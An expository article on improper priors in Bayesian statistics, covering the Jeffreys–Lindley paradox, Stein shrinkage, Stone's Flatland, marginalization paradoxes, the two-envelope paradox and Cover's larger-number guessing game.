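No probability measure spreads probability evenly over the whole real line, but statisticians often calculate as if one did. Before looking at the data, they give every interval a weight equal to its length and use this weighting as a prior. Such a prior is called improper because its total weight is infinite, whereas a proper prior has a total weight of 1. In their review *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, Kass and Wasserman (1996) observe that most Bayesian analyses use "noninformative" priors, which come from a formal rule. Many of these rules produce improper priors.

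### One measurement

Suppose we measure an unknown quantity θ once. The reading x is θ plus an error, and the error follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) Given θ, the density of the reading is

e^(−(x − θ)²/2) / √(2π).

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each θ by this density, then divides by the total. With a flat prior, every θ has the same weight c, so the product is c times the density. Swapping x and θ doesn't change the density, so as a function of θ it is also a bell curve with area 1. The area under the product is therefore c, and dividing by it leaves

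e^(−(θ − x)²/2) / √(2π).

The posterior is a bell curve centred at x with variance 1. The prior's infinite total weight causes no problem, because the constant c cancels. If the reading is 3, for example, θ lies between 1.04 and 4.96 with probability 95 percent.

We can compare this with a proper prior, a bell curve centred at 0 with variance v. The posterior is then a bell curve with mean x/(1 + 1/v) and variance 1/(1 + 1/v), by a standard formula that Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) derive in *The Bayesian Way*. For v = 100 and x = 3, the mean is 2.97 and the variance is 0.99, so the flat prior gives nearly the same answer.

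How closely the two means agree depends on the reading. If x were 1,000, the proper prior would give a mean of about 990, ten units below the flat prior's. But under that proper prior, readings have a standard deviation of about 10, so a reading of 1,000 is practically impossible. The two means differ by x/(v + 1), and a typical reading has size √(v + 1), so the typical difference is 1/√(v + 1). That is 0.1 for v = 100 and 0.001 for v = 1,000,000. As the proper prior gets wider, the flat prior approximates it better for typical readings.

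### When the posterior is proper

The calculation works because a reading of 3 makes distant values of θ so unlikely that the area under the product of the prior weight and the density of the data is finite. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (Lindqvist and Taraldsen, 2017) states the general condition that the posterior is proper if this area is finite and above zero.

Suppose the instrument shows only whether the reading is positive, and this reading is positive. A positive reading is almost certain when θ is large, so the likelihood times the flat prior c stays close to c for all large θ. The area under this product is infinite, so the posterior is improper too.

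Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2018) give a more practical example in *Statistics with improper posteriors*. A detector clicks at an unknown average rate λ, and the prior gives each rate the weight 1/λ, so the rates from 1 to 2 have the same total weight as those from 10 to 20. After at least one click, the posterior is proper. If the detector records no clicks for a time t, the posterior is improper, because the prior times the likelihood is e^(−λt)/λ, which has infinite area near zero. The absence of clicks is no evidence against very low rates, so it doesn't reduce the infinite weight the prior gives them.

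Another common improper prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, gives an unknown chance p of success the weight 1/(p(1 − p)). After 3 successes in 10 trials, the posterior mean is exactly 3/10, whereas a uniform prior between 0 and 1 gives 1/3. But if every trial succeeds or every trial fails, the posterior is improper. Statisticians can easily miss this because they often work out a posterior only up to a constant and don't check that its total is finite.

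### What a flat prior assumes

Even a proper posterior can be hard to believe. Suppose θ is the effect of a treatment and the reading is 1, only one standard deviation from zero. If the treatment did nothing, chance would produce a reading at least this far from zero about 32 percent of the time. Yet a flat prior gives an 84 percent probability that the effect is positive, or odds of more than 5 to 1.

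If we expect mostly small effects and use a bell curve with variance 1/4 as the prior, the probability is 67 percent, or odds of about 2 to 1. The flat prior gives an effect between 1,000 and 1,001 as much weight as one between 0 and 1, though hardly anyone believes the two are equally likely for a treatment. A reader commenting on *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, calls a uniform prior between two very large limits "extremely informative". A prior that is flat for θ is also not flat for θ³, as with Bertrand's number and its square.

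### Testing whether the quantity is exactly zero

A flat prior gives no weight to any single value, so the probability that θ is exactly 0 stays zero whatever we measure. To test whether θ = 0, statisticians put a probability of, say, 1/2 on that value and spread the other half over the remaining values.

Suppose we spread it as a bell curve with variance v. If θ is 0, the reading has variance 1, and otherwise it has variance v + 1. The posterior odds in favour of 0 are the ratio of the two densities at x:

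√(v + 1) × e^(−(x²/2) × v/(v + 1)).

For x = 3, this gives the odds in the last column. The middle column shows the posterior mean from the same bell curve when we don't single out 0.

| Prior variance v | Posterior mean | Odds in favour of exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.97 | 0.12 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.9997 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.999997 | 11 to 1 |

A wider prior barely changes the estimate, but it reverses the result of the test. When v is a million, more than 99 percent of the alternative's probability is on values of θ more than 10 units from zero. A reading near 3 is therefore less likely under the alternative than if θ were 0, even though a reading at least that far from zero occurs only 0.27 percent of the time when θ is 0.

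This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, named after the statisticians Harold Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley. The odds in favour of 0 grow without limit as v does. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2015) notes that with an infinite variance we would choose 0 regardless of the data.

Lindley's 1957 version kept the prior fixed and increased the number of measurements. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) describes how the Bayesian evidence against 0 shrinks towards nothing as the sample grows, if the data stay equally significant by the usual test. The same formula explains this. The average of 10,000 measurements has a standard deviation of 0.01, so an average of 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero. A prior variance of 100 is now a million times the variance of the average, and the odds are again 11 to 1 in favour of 0.

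A flat weight c for the alternative doesn't help, because c multiplies only one side of the comparison and no longer cancels. *Approximation of improper priors* (2013) works out the case where the point 0 has the same weight as each unit of length. The posterior probability of 0 is then at most 28.5 percent, even if the reading is exactly 0.

Taraldsen and colleagues point out that the answer also depends on the unit of length. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of one metre and the reading is 3 metres. If the prior gives 0 the same weight as each one-metre interval, the posterior probability of 0 is 0.4 percent. If it gives 0 the same weight as each one-kilometre interval, the probability is 82 percent.

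*On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) concludes that statisticians should not use improper priors to test a single exact value. We can avoid the problem by asking whether θ is close to 0 rather than exactly 0. With a flat prior and a reading of 3, the probability that θ lies between −0.1 and 0.1 is about 0.09 percent, and c cancels as before. But this is a different question, and we have to choose how wide the interval should be.

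Some of the disagreement between the two kinds of test remains even when the prior isn't very wide. Taraldsen and colleagues cite a result from James Berger's 1985 textbook. It covers priors that put probability 1/2 on 0 and spread the rest symmetrically around 0, with density that never increases with distance from 0. For a reading just significant at the 5 percent level, every such prior gives 0 a posterior probability of at least 29 percent.

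### Estimating several quantities at once

Suppose we measure k separate quantities once each, with independent errors of variance 1. A flat prior for all of them gives the readings as the best estimates. Each has an expected squared error of 1, so the total is k. Stein (1956) proved in *Inadmissibility of the usual estimator for the mean* that when k is at least 3, some other estimate has a smaller expected total squared error whatever the true values are. *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage* (2012) calls this "probably the most startling statistical discovery of the past century".

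In 1961 Willard James and Stein published an estimate that does better. It multiplies every reading by 1 − (k − 2)/S, where S is the sum of the squared readings. For readings of 3, 1 and −1, S is 11, so the estimates are 2.73, 0.91 and −0.91.

To see why this helps, let gᵢ = (k − 2)xᵢ/S be the amount we subtract from reading xᵢ. Expanding the square gives an expected total error of

k − 2 × average of Σ(xᵢ − θᵢ)gᵢ + average of Σgᵢ².

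For normal errors, integration by parts shows that the average of (xᵢ − θᵢ)gᵢ equals the average rate at which gᵢ changes with xᵢ. Those rates add up to (k − 2)²/S, and so do the squares gᵢ². The expected total error is therefore

k − (k − 2)² × average of 1/S,

which is below k for all true values. If three true values are all 0, the error falls from 3 to 2. If they are far from 0, S is large and the improvement is tiny. The improvement is in the total, so the estimate of one particular quantity can get worse.

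Whatever the true values are, the sum of the squared readings exceeds the sum of the squared true values by k on average, because the errors add to it. But someone with a flat prior who sees the readings expects the sum of the squared true values to exceed the sum of the squared readings by k. A flat prior in many dimensions gives most of its weight to points far from the origin, because there is more space there.

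This cannot happen with a proper prior. An estimate with a smaller expected error for every true value would also have a smaller average error over the prior, but the posterior mean already minimizes that average. With a flat prior the average is infinite, so the argument fails. Some improper priors still give estimates that can't be beaten. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012) notes that with one or two quantities, no estimate improves on the readings everywhere. For three or more, *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* (2012) describes Stein's "harmonic" prior, which is improper but not flat and gives an estimate that no other can beat.

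### Stone's Flatland

In 1976 the statistician Mervyn Stone published an example, known as Flatland, in which a flat prior gives a much worse answer. A walker takes steps north, south, east or west, each with probability 1/4, and keeps a record of the path. If a step directly reverses the last one on the record, both are erased. For example, walking north, east and then west leaves only north on the record. Returning to a point by a different route erases nothing, so walking round a block leaves four steps on the record.

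After an unknown number of steps, the record is θ, which we don't see. The walker takes one more step, and we see the new record, x. We want to know whether the last step made the path longer or shorter.

If θ is empty, the last step always extends the path. Otherwise, only one of the four possible steps shortens it, so the last step extends it with probability 3/4.

Now we calculate the answer from x. If x is north, east, there are four possibilities for θ:

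- north, followed by a step east
- north, east, north, followed by a step south
- north, east, east, followed by a step west
- north, east, south, followed by a step north

Each of these records would lead to x with probability 1/4. A flat prior gives all records the same weight, so each has a posterior probability of 1/4, and only in the first case did the last step extend the path. The same is true for every nonempty x, so the posterior probability of an extension is 1/4 whatever we see. (If x is empty, it is zero.)

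A person who trusts this posterior would sell a contract for 30 cents that pays $1 if the last step extended the path. She would lose at least 45 cents on average, whatever the old record was. Statisticians call such a conflict strong inconsistency. Eaton and Freedman (2004) explain in *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors* that it generally amounts to a Dutch book. They construct one against a prior that statisticians often recommend for covariance matrices, which describe how several quantities vary together.

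No proper prior can produce this result. Under a proper prior, the overall probability of an extension is an average over the old records, so it is at least 3/4. It is also an average over the new records, so if every posterior probability were at most 1/4, the overall probability would be at most 1/4 too, which is a contradiction. The flat prior avoids this contradiction only because its total is infinite and the overall probability is therefore undefined, which makes this another failure of conglomerability.

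### Most paths are near the edge

Making all records of at most M steps equally likely shows what goes wrong. There are 4 records of one step, 12 of two steps, 36 of three, and so on, so about two-thirds of the records have the maximum length M. If x has M or M + 1 steps, the last step must have extended the path, because otherwise θ would have more than M steps. *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments* (Druilhet, 2015) calculates that x has one of these two lengths with probability about 2/3. For shorter nonempty records, the posterior probability of an extension is 1/4, as with the flat prior. The average probability of an extension is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 3/4, as it should be.

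For any particular x, the flat prior gives the correct answer once M is large enough. But a larger M also makes longer records likely, so x is still at the edge two-thirds of the time. On the real line, by contrast, only a small share of the interval from −M to M lies within a few units of its ends, and that share tends to zero as M grows. Records in Flatland branch like the endless network in which most junctions lie near the edge, except that each junction has four branches instead of three.

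Druilhet attributes the problem to the choice of prior, not to its infinite total. A prior that is flat over records gives length k + 1 nine times as much weight as length k − 1, which turns odds of 3 to 1 in favour of an extension into odds of 3 to 9. If we instead give every length the same weight and divide it equally among the records of that length, the prior is still improper, but the posterior probability of an extension is 3/4 for records of at least two steps.

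He also argues that a proper prior doesn't protect a statistician who chooses it only for convenience. If she is sure that the path has fewer than a few hundred thousand steps, she might set M at several million to be safe. Every x she could realistically see is then far from the edge, and her posterior probability of an extension is 1/4, although the true frequency is 3/4.

Donald Fraser, Georges Monette and Kai Wang Ng published a similar example with whole numbers in 1985. From a positive integer θ, we move to 2θ, to 2θ + 1, or to half of θ rounded down, each with probability 1/3. (From 1, the last move stays at 1.) From 5, for instance, we reach 10, 11 or 2. The new number is larger than the old one with probability 2/3. But if we see a 5 and use a flat prior, the old number was 10, 11 or 2 with equal probability, so the new number is larger with probability only 1/3. The example resembles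 Flatland because, in binary, each move adds a digit at the end or removes one.

### What proper priors can approximate

Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (October 2026) prove a general version of this in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*. They take the largest difference between the probabilities that an improper prior's posterior and a proper prior's posterior give to any one event, then average it over the data expected under the proper prior. If the improper prior is strongly inconsistent, the average can't fall below a fixed positive amount, whichever proper prior we choose.

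In Flatland, that amount is 1/2. Under any proper prior, the posterior probability of an extension averages at least 3/4, while the flat prior's posterior probability is at most 1/4 for every x, so the two differ by at least 1/2 on average. The uniform prior on records of at most M steps comes very close to this lower bound, because its posterior differs from the flat prior's by 3/4 at the edge, which x reaches about two-thirds of the time, and matches it elsewhere.

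For a single measurement on the line, the average difference tends to zero as the proper prior gets wider. Yet even this flat prior has a mild form of the same conflict. Given any reading x, the posterior probability that θ is farther from zero than x is above 1/2, but given any θ, the probability of the same event is below 1/2. The two probabilities are 66 and 34 percent when the given value is 0.5, but at 3 each differs from 1/2 by only about one in a billion. No proper prior can have this conflict, because both probabilities would have to average to the same overall probability. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié call it weak inconsistency and show that it doesn't prevent good approximation on average. A wide proper prior makes small values of θ, where the conflict matters, very unlikely.

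Whether an approximation succeeds can depend on how we cut off the prior. For example, the weight 1 + e^θ is nearly flat far to the left of zero and grows exponentially to the right. If we restrict it to the interval from −n to n, nearly all the weight lies close to the right-hand end, and the average difference doesn't tend to zero. If we instead use the interval from −e^(2n) to n, the long flat part on the left outweighs the rest, and the difference tends to zero. So an improper prior can pass this test because the approximations make the troublesome observations improbable. Passing is then weak support for using the prior when such an observation occurs.

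### Two answers from the same lifetimes

Improper priors cause another kind of conflict, called a marginalization paradox. Stone and Philip Dawid published an early example in 1972. Suppose two lamps with lifetimes X and Y fail at average rates of θφ and φ respectively, so θ is the ratio of the two rates. We want to learn only θ.

The ratio z = Y/X has density θ/(θ + z)², whatever φ is. Suppose θ is either 1 or 4, with equal prior probability, and the lamps last equally long, so z = 1. The density is 1/4 for θ = 1 and 4/25 for θ = 4, so the posterior probability that θ = 1 is 61 percent.

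Another analyst uses both lifetimes and a flat prior over all positive values of φ. Integrating over φ replaces the earlier density with θ/(θ + z)³, apart from a factor that doesn't involve θ. The values are now 1/8 and 4/125, and θ = 1 has a probability of 80 percent. This answer also depends on the lifetimes only through z, so it seems that both analysts used the same information and should agree.

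Lindqvist and Taraldsen trace the mistake to a rule that holds for proper distributions. By this rule, if the posterior given X and z depends only on z, it is also the posterior given z alone. Under the flat prior for φ, even a bounded range of z values has infinite total weight, so their theory does not define the posterior given z alone.

Under a proper prior with φ uniform between 0 and M, 61 percent is right for someone who learns only z. For someone who learns both lifetimes, the answer also depends on X, and it is close to 80 percent only if the lifetimes are long compared with 1/M. But most failure rates under this prior are a sizeable fraction of M, so typical lifetimes are not that long. Raising M shortens typical lifetimes by the same factor, so this remains true however large M is, much as the data in Flatland stay near the edge.

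The conflict disappears if we assign φ the weight 1/φ, because both calculations then give 61 percent. Lindqvist and Taraldsen consider this agreement a coincidence, since z alone still has infinite weight. *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology*, a comment on a different paper about the same example, treats the infinite prior for φ as at best a convenient approximation. Any real instrument sets some limit on φ, so we should check the result against proper priors.

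*The marginalization paradox and the formal Bayes' law* (2007) says that such conflicts arise in ordinary problems, though these need certain symmetries. Wallstrom writes in *The marginalization paradox does not* that these paradoxes and strong inconsistency seem to have persuaded most statisticians in the 1970s to abandon improper priors. But improper priors remain common in practice.

### Three readings of an improper prior

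Statisticians who use improper priors disagree about what these priors mean. The most common view is that an improper prior is a limit of proper priors. This justifies the flat prior for a single measurement, where wide proper priors give nearly the same posterior for the readings we should expect. It doesn't justify the flat prior in Flatland, even though the posterior for each fixed record converges. A defence based on limits therefore has to show that the approximation is good for typical data, as well as that the posterior converges for each fixed observation.

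One can also treat the prior, in the spirit of de Finetti, as a probability that is only finitely additive. The total is then 1, but every bounded range of θ has probability zero. Heath and Sudderth (1989), in *Coherent Inference from Improper Priors and from Finitely Additive Priors*, give conditions under which the usual posterior from an improper prior is coherent, meaning safe from certain losing combinations of bets. They also give an example of a finitely additive prior that has no posterior.

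Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2021) showed that the two kinds of limit capture different features of the same proper priors, so the two interpretations are not interchangeable. Their construction for the whole numbers also works for our reading of 3. With probability 1/√n, θ has a density proportional to e^θ between −√n and √n, and otherwise it is uniform over the rest of the range from −n to n. As n grows, these priors have the same finitely additive limits as uniform priors, but the posterior approaches a bell curve centred at 4, whereas uniform priors give one centred at 3. The finitely additive limits therefore don't determine what we should conclude from the reading.

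Conversely, two sequences of proper priors can have the same improper limit but different finitely additive limits. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié show this for priors on a chance of success that approach Haldane's prior. In one sequence, the probability piles up equally near 0 and 1, and in the other, nine-tenths of it piles up near 0.

In *Conditional probability and improper priors*, Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2016) prefer to treat an improper prior as a measure that yields only conditional probabilities. For any set B with finite, positive weight, the probability of A given B is the weight of the part of A inside B, divided by the weight of B. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes none of these probabilities. Alfréd Rényi built a theory of probability on this idea in 1955 and credited it to Kolmogorov, who hadn't published it.

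Audiences often tell Taraldsen and Lindqvist that improper priors are just limits of proper ones, so nobody needs a separate theory. Taraldsen and Lindqvist reply that real numbers are limits of rational numbers, but most people use the reals without thinking about the rationals.

Under this interpretation, even some improper posteriors are meaningful. After one unit of time without a click, the detector's rate has the weight e^(−λ)/λ. The total weight is infinite, but we can still compare ranges of finite weight. Rates from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 1 to 2 had equal weight before the silence, but afterwards the lower range has about 3.5 times the weight of the higher one. Lindqvist and Taraldsen wrote in 2017 that their theory had no improper posteriors, but a year later, with Tufto, they extended it to include them.

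Treating the prior this way removes the contradictions by limiting which probabilities exist, but some of the resulting posteriors are poor guides to betting. In Flatland, the conditional probability of an extension given x is still 1/4, yet a person who sells contracts at 30 cents loses at least 45 cents on average, whatever the old record was.

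## Two envelopes, and guessing the larger of two hidden numbers

Two well-known decision puzzles also seem to need a uniform distribution that doesn't exist. In both, a player sees one of two numbers and must choose without knowing whether the other is larger or smaller.

### The argument for switching envelopes

Suppose one envelope holds twice as much money as another. A player picks one at random, opens it, finds y dollars, and may then switch. The other envelope holds either 2y or y/2. If she thinks these are equally likely, it holds on average

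1/2 × 2y + 1/2 × y/2 = 5y/4,

so switching gains her y/4 on average. This works for every y, so she seems to have a reason to switch before she even opens the envelope. But if she does that, the same argument tells her to switch back.

The calculation is correct for a slightly different game, which Nalebuff describes in *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener*. Someone puts money in Ali's envelope, then tosses a coin to decide whether to put twice or half as much in Baba's. If Ali finds $10, Baba has $5 or $20 with equal probability, so Ali gains $2.50 on average by trading. In the usual puzzle, someone fills both envelopes first, and chance decides only which one the player gets.

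Suppose she hasn't looked inside, and the envelopes hold $50 and $100. Switching is equally likely to gain or lose $50, so she gains nothing on average. The ratio of the other envelope's amount to hers is either 2 or 1/2, which averages 1.25, but the ratio of her amount to the other's also averages 1.25. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, accepts the average ratio as correct but rejects using it to choose an envelope. Doubling $50 changes the ratio more than halving $100 does, although each changes the amount by $50.

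Once she has seen y, she needs to know how likely it is to be the smaller amount.

### How likely y is to be the smaller amount

Let f be the density of the smaller amount, and consider a short range from y to y + d. The player can find an amount in this range in two ways:

- The smaller amount lies between y and y + d, which has probability of about f(y) × d, and she picks the envelope that contains it.
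- The smaller amount lies between y/2 and y/2 + d/2, which has probability of about f(y/2) × d/2, and she picks the other envelope.

She picks each envelope half the time, so that factor cancels, and so does d. The probability that y is the smaller amount is therefore

f(y) / (f(y) + f(y/2)/2).

We divide f(y/2) by 2 because doubling stretches a range, so that amounts from 50 to 51 become amounts from 100 to 102. This step is easy to forget, and Chalmers found that an earlier analysis by Castell and Batens had left it out.

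If f is flat, f(y) equals f(y/2), so y is the smaller amount with probability 2/3. The other envelope holds 2/3 × 2y + 1/3 × y/2 = 3y/2 on average, so switching gains y/2, twice as much as in the original argument.

Whole-dollar amounts show where the 2/3 comes from. Suppose the smaller amount is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. An odd amount must be the smaller one, while an even amount up to 1,000 is equally likely to be the smaller or the larger. Even amounts in this range come up twice as often as odd ones, because each belongs to two possible pairs. An amount up to 1,000 is therefore the smaller one with probability 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

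The odds are even at every y only if f(y/2) = 2f(y), so the density must halve whenever the amount doubles. The range from 2 to 4 is twice as wide as the range from 1 to 2 but has half the density, so the smaller amount would be equally likely to fall in either. The same would be true of the ranges 4 to 8, 8 to 16, 1/2 to 1 and so on. This would be a fair lottery over infinitely many ranges, which no probability measure allows.

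The weight 1/y satisfies this condition. Gill (2020), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, points out that other weights do too, if they repeat the same pattern from each range to the next. But only 1/y works if we also require even odds when one envelope holds three times the amount in the other, or any other multiple of it. This weight treats equal distances on a logarithmic scale equally.

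So it isn't quite right to say that the switching argument assumes a uniform prior over the amounts. Nalebuff says this, using a formula that leaves out the change in width. Storkey, in *Money Trouble*, also says that even odds would require an infinite uniform distribution. This is true if the only possible amounts are powers of 2, since each pair must then be equally likely, but in that case the uniform distribution is over the exponents, not the amounts.

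### Cutting off the two priors

The two improper priors also behave differently when we cut them off. If the smaller amount is uniform between 0 and 1,000, the player finds less than $1,000 with probability 3/4, and in that case she holds the smaller amount with probability 2/3. If she finds more than $1,000, she certainly holds the larger amount. Her overall probability of holding the smaller amount is therefore 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, as expected. These proportions are the same however high the limit is, so the flat prior's answer of 2/3 is always wrong for a quarter of draws, much as the edge in Flatland never becomes unlikely.

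If we instead use the weight 1/y only when the smaller amount y is between 1 and 2¹⁰⁰, the odds are exactly even in 99 percent of draws. Widening the range brings this share as close to 100 percent as we like. Gill therefore doesn't think it is wrong for someone who knows almost nothing about the amounts to treat the odds as even.

But such a person still shouldn't always switch. Suppose there are ten equally likely pairs, from $1 and $2 up to $512 and $1,024. If she finds any amount from $2 to $512, the other envelope is equally likely to hold double or half, and switching gains a quarter of that amount on average. If she finds $1, switching gains $1. Switching loses only if she finds $1,024, which happens one time in 20. She then loses $512, an average loss of $25.60 per game, which equals the total average gain from the other amounts.

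If two people each hold one of these envelopes, they will never agree to trade. Anyone with $1,024 refuses. Someone with $512 then knows that the other person will agree only if they have $256, so she refuses too. The same reasoning applies to $256 and to each smaller amount. Nalebuff uses a similar argument for Ali and Baba when the amount in the envelopes is limited.

### Broome's proper prior

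*The two-envelope paradox* (Broome, 1995) describes proper priors that produce the paradox, so an improper prior is not required. Storkey later says that any prior under which switching is always favourable must be improper, and leaves the proof to the reader, but no proof exists because Broome's priors are counterexamples.

The best-known example gives the pair 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ a probability of 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The pair $1 and $2 has probability 1/3, the pair $2 and $4 has 2/9, and the pair $4 and $8 has 4/27. Each pair is two-thirds as likely as the one before, and the probabilities add up to 1.

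If the player finds $1, the other envelope holds $2. If she finds a larger amount y, it belongs to two possible pairs, and the pair in which y is the smaller amount is two-thirds as likely as the other. So y is the smaller amount with probability (2/3)/(1 + 2/3) = 2/5, and the other envelope holds on average

2/5 × 2y + 3/5 × y/2 = 11y/10.

Switching gains y/10 for every y above 1, even though the other envelope probably holds less.

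More generally, suppose each pair is r times as likely as the one before. An amount y above the minimum is then the smaller one with probability r/(1 + r), and switching gains on average if r is greater than 1/2. But each pair also holds twice as much money as the one before. If r is greater than 1/2, each pair therefore adds more to the average than the previous one, so the average is infinite. In Broome's example, the average of the smaller amount is

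1/3 + 4/9 + 16/27 + ...,

which grows without limit.

The same thing happens with continuous amounts. Chalmers uses a density proportional to 1/y^1.5 above some minimum, which has a finite total area but an infinite average. If your envelope holds an amount y that is at least twice the minimum, the other envelope holds about 1.12y on average.

If the average amount is finite, no prior can make switching favourable at every y. Averaging the other envelope's expected content given y over all y gives its overall average, which by symmetry equals the overall average of the player's own envelope. If the other envelope held more than y on average at every y, its overall average would be larger. The paradox therefore requires an infinite average, as Chalmers and Ackermans both prove.

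### Why the expected gain is undefined

Before the player opens her envelope, each pair gives her an equal chance of gaining or losing the same amount by switching. The pair $1 and $2 contributes 1/6 × $1 to the average gain and the same amount to the average loss. The contributions from the first three pairs, in dollars, are

+1/6, −1/6, +2/9, −2/9, +8/27, −8/27.

The gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. The total therefore depends on how we group them:

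| What we hold fixed | Contributions to the average gain |
|---|---|
| The pair of amounts | 0, 0, 0, ... |
| The amount in her envelope | +1/6, +1/18, +2/27, ... |
| The amount in the other envelope | −1/6, −1/18, −2/27, ... |

The second row is the argument for switching, and the third is the equally good argument for staying. In *Paradoxes For Probability*, Norton distinguishes this ill-defined expected value from an infinite one.

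This resembles the failures of conglomerability in Dubins's example, but here the probabilities are countably additive. Only the expected values fail in this way, because the possible gains and losses are unbounded.

These failures can also cost money. Suppose two people with Broome's prior each open one of the two envelopes and care only about their average winnings. Each expects to gain at least 20 cents by trading, whatever they find. Neither learns anything from the other's willingness to trade, because both would trade whatever amount they found. A broker could therefore charge each of them 10 cents to arrange the trade, even though trading can't increase their combined total.

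### From switching at every amount to switching unseen

Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, uses a simpler case to show where the argument goes wrong. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, puts $2ⁿ in the first envelope, where n is the number of tosses, and then repeats the procedure for the second envelope. Each possible value of n contributes 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = $1 to the expected amount in an envelope, so that expected amount is infinite. The setup comes from the St Petersburg paradox, which concerns how much such a gamble is worth.

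Whatever finite amount the player finds, the average content of the other envelope is infinite, so she wants to switch. But the two envelopes are exactly alike before she opens either one, so wanting to switch after seeing any particular amount doesn't give her a reason to switch before looking. Chalmers concludes that the original paradox has two possible solutions. If the average is finite, there are some amounts at which she doesn't gain by switching. If it is infinite, she can gain by switching at every amount, but it doesn't follow that she should switch before looking.

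Ackermans finds five versions of the argument in the literature on infinite averages. One makes a mathematical mistake. It concludes that the other envelope has a higher overall average because it has a higher average at every y, although both overall averages are infinite. The other four rely on questionable decision rules:

- Switch if the gain she would expect after looking is positive on average.
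- Value each option now at the value she expects to give it later.
- Avoid an option if she is certain that her future, better-informed self will prefer the other one.
- Choose an option if its expected gain is positive in every one of a countable list of cases.

All four sound reasonable, but they support the opposite choice equally well. If the player imagines learning the amount in the other envelope instead of her own, they imply that she should keep her envelope. The rules give no reason for one amount to matter more than the other when she hasn't seen either.

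Some economists avoid the problem by requiring payoffs, or the value people place on them, to have an upper limit. Gill considers this too easy, because expected values can mislead even when everything is finite. Suppose we stop Broome's prior after 20 pairs. Switching is then favourable at every amount except $1,048,576, which the player finds about once in 13,300 games. The average gain at the other amounts comes entirely from equally rare games in which the other envelope holds $1,048,576. By symmetry, someone who always switches for a thousand games is equally likely to finish ahead of or behind someone who never switches.

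So the paradox can arise even with a proper prior. Exactly even odds at every amount require an improper prior, but the argument for switching needs only odds that are good enough, and some proper priors provide them. With those priors, the paradox comes from very large amounts that contribute a great deal to the average despite their small probabilities.

### Cover's guessing game

*Pick the Largest Number* (Cover, 1987) describes the second puzzle, which doesn't involve money. An opponent writes any two different numbers on separate slips of paper. The player picks a slip at random, looks at the number, and has to say whether it is the larger one. She can win half the time by guessing at random, and it seems that she can't do better, since she knows nothing about how the opponent chose the numbers.

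But she can, by first drawing a random threshold from a distribution that gives every interval a positive probability, such as the standard normal distribution. She then says "larger" if the number on her slip is above the threshold and "smaller" if it is below.

- If the threshold is below both numbers, she always says "larger" and is right half the time.
- If it is above both, she always says "smaller" and is again right half the time.
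- If it falls between them, she is always right.

Her probability of winning is therefore 1/2 plus half the probability that the threshold falls between the two numbers. If they are 0 and 1, a standard normal threshold falls between them about 34 percent of the time, so she wins with probability about 0.67. If they are 3 and 4, her probability of winning is about 0.5007. If they are 1,000 and 1,001, it still exceeds 1/2, but by a decimal that begins with more than 200,000 zeros.

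A threshold also helps with the envelopes. If the player switches only when y is below the threshold, her average winnings rise by half the smaller amount times the probability that the threshold falls between the two amounts. If the envelopes hold $50 and $100 and the threshold is drawn uniformly between $0 and $200, her average rises from $75 to $81.25. So looking in the envelope can be useful, although it never justifies switching at every amount.

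### Which guessing rules work

Diamond (2018), in *A Generalized Cover's Problem*, gives a formula that covers every way of guessing. Let g(x) be the probability that the player says "larger" when she sees x. If the numbers are a and b, with a smaller than b, she wins with probability

1/2 × g(b) + 1/2 × (1 − g(a)) = 1/2 + (g(b) − g(a))/2.

This probability is above 1/2 for every pair exactly when g always increases with x. *Guess the Larger Number* (Gnedin, 2016) shows that, under mild technical conditions, any rule that beats 1/2 for every pair is equivalent to a threshold rule, unless another rule does at least as well for every pair and better for some.

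These rules work because the player picks the slip at random. Diamond also considers a game in which the opponent shows the player one number and then decides at random whether to write a larger or a smaller one. The odds are even whatever number she sees, as with Ali's envelope, so no rule wins more than half the time.

The player can do much better if the opponent must write three numbers. In an example from Gnedin, she turns over two of three shuffled slips and has to say whether the second number is larger than the hidden third. She uses the first number as the threshold, saying "larger" if the second is above it. All six orders of the three numbers are equally likely, so the first falls between the other two with probability 1/3. She always wins in that case and wins half the time otherwise, so her overall probability of winning is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. This works however large the numbers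 are and however far apart they lie, because the threshold is one of the opponent's own numbers.

### An opponent who is hard to beat

With two numbers, the opponent can make the player's advantage as small as they like. They pick a whole number k uniformly from 1 to n and write k and k + 1. By Diamond's formula, the player's probability of winning, averaged over k, is 1/2 plus 1/(2n) times the sum

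(g(2) − g(1)) + (g(3) − g(2)) + ... + (g(n + 1) − g(n)).

Everything cancels except g(n + 1) − g(1), which is at most 1. So no rule can win with probability above

1/2 + 1/(2n),

even if the player knows exactly how the opponent chooses k. With n = 1,000, that is 50.05 percent. If she sees any number from 2 to n, it is equally likely to be the larger or the smaller. She learns something only from 1 and n + 1, which together come up once in n games on average.

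If the rules allow only whole numbers from 1 to n + 1, Gnedin shows that the player can guarantee the same probability. She picks one of the n gaps between neighbouring numbers at random and puts the threshold there. Any two different numbers have at least one gap between them, so the threshold separates them with probability at least 1/n.

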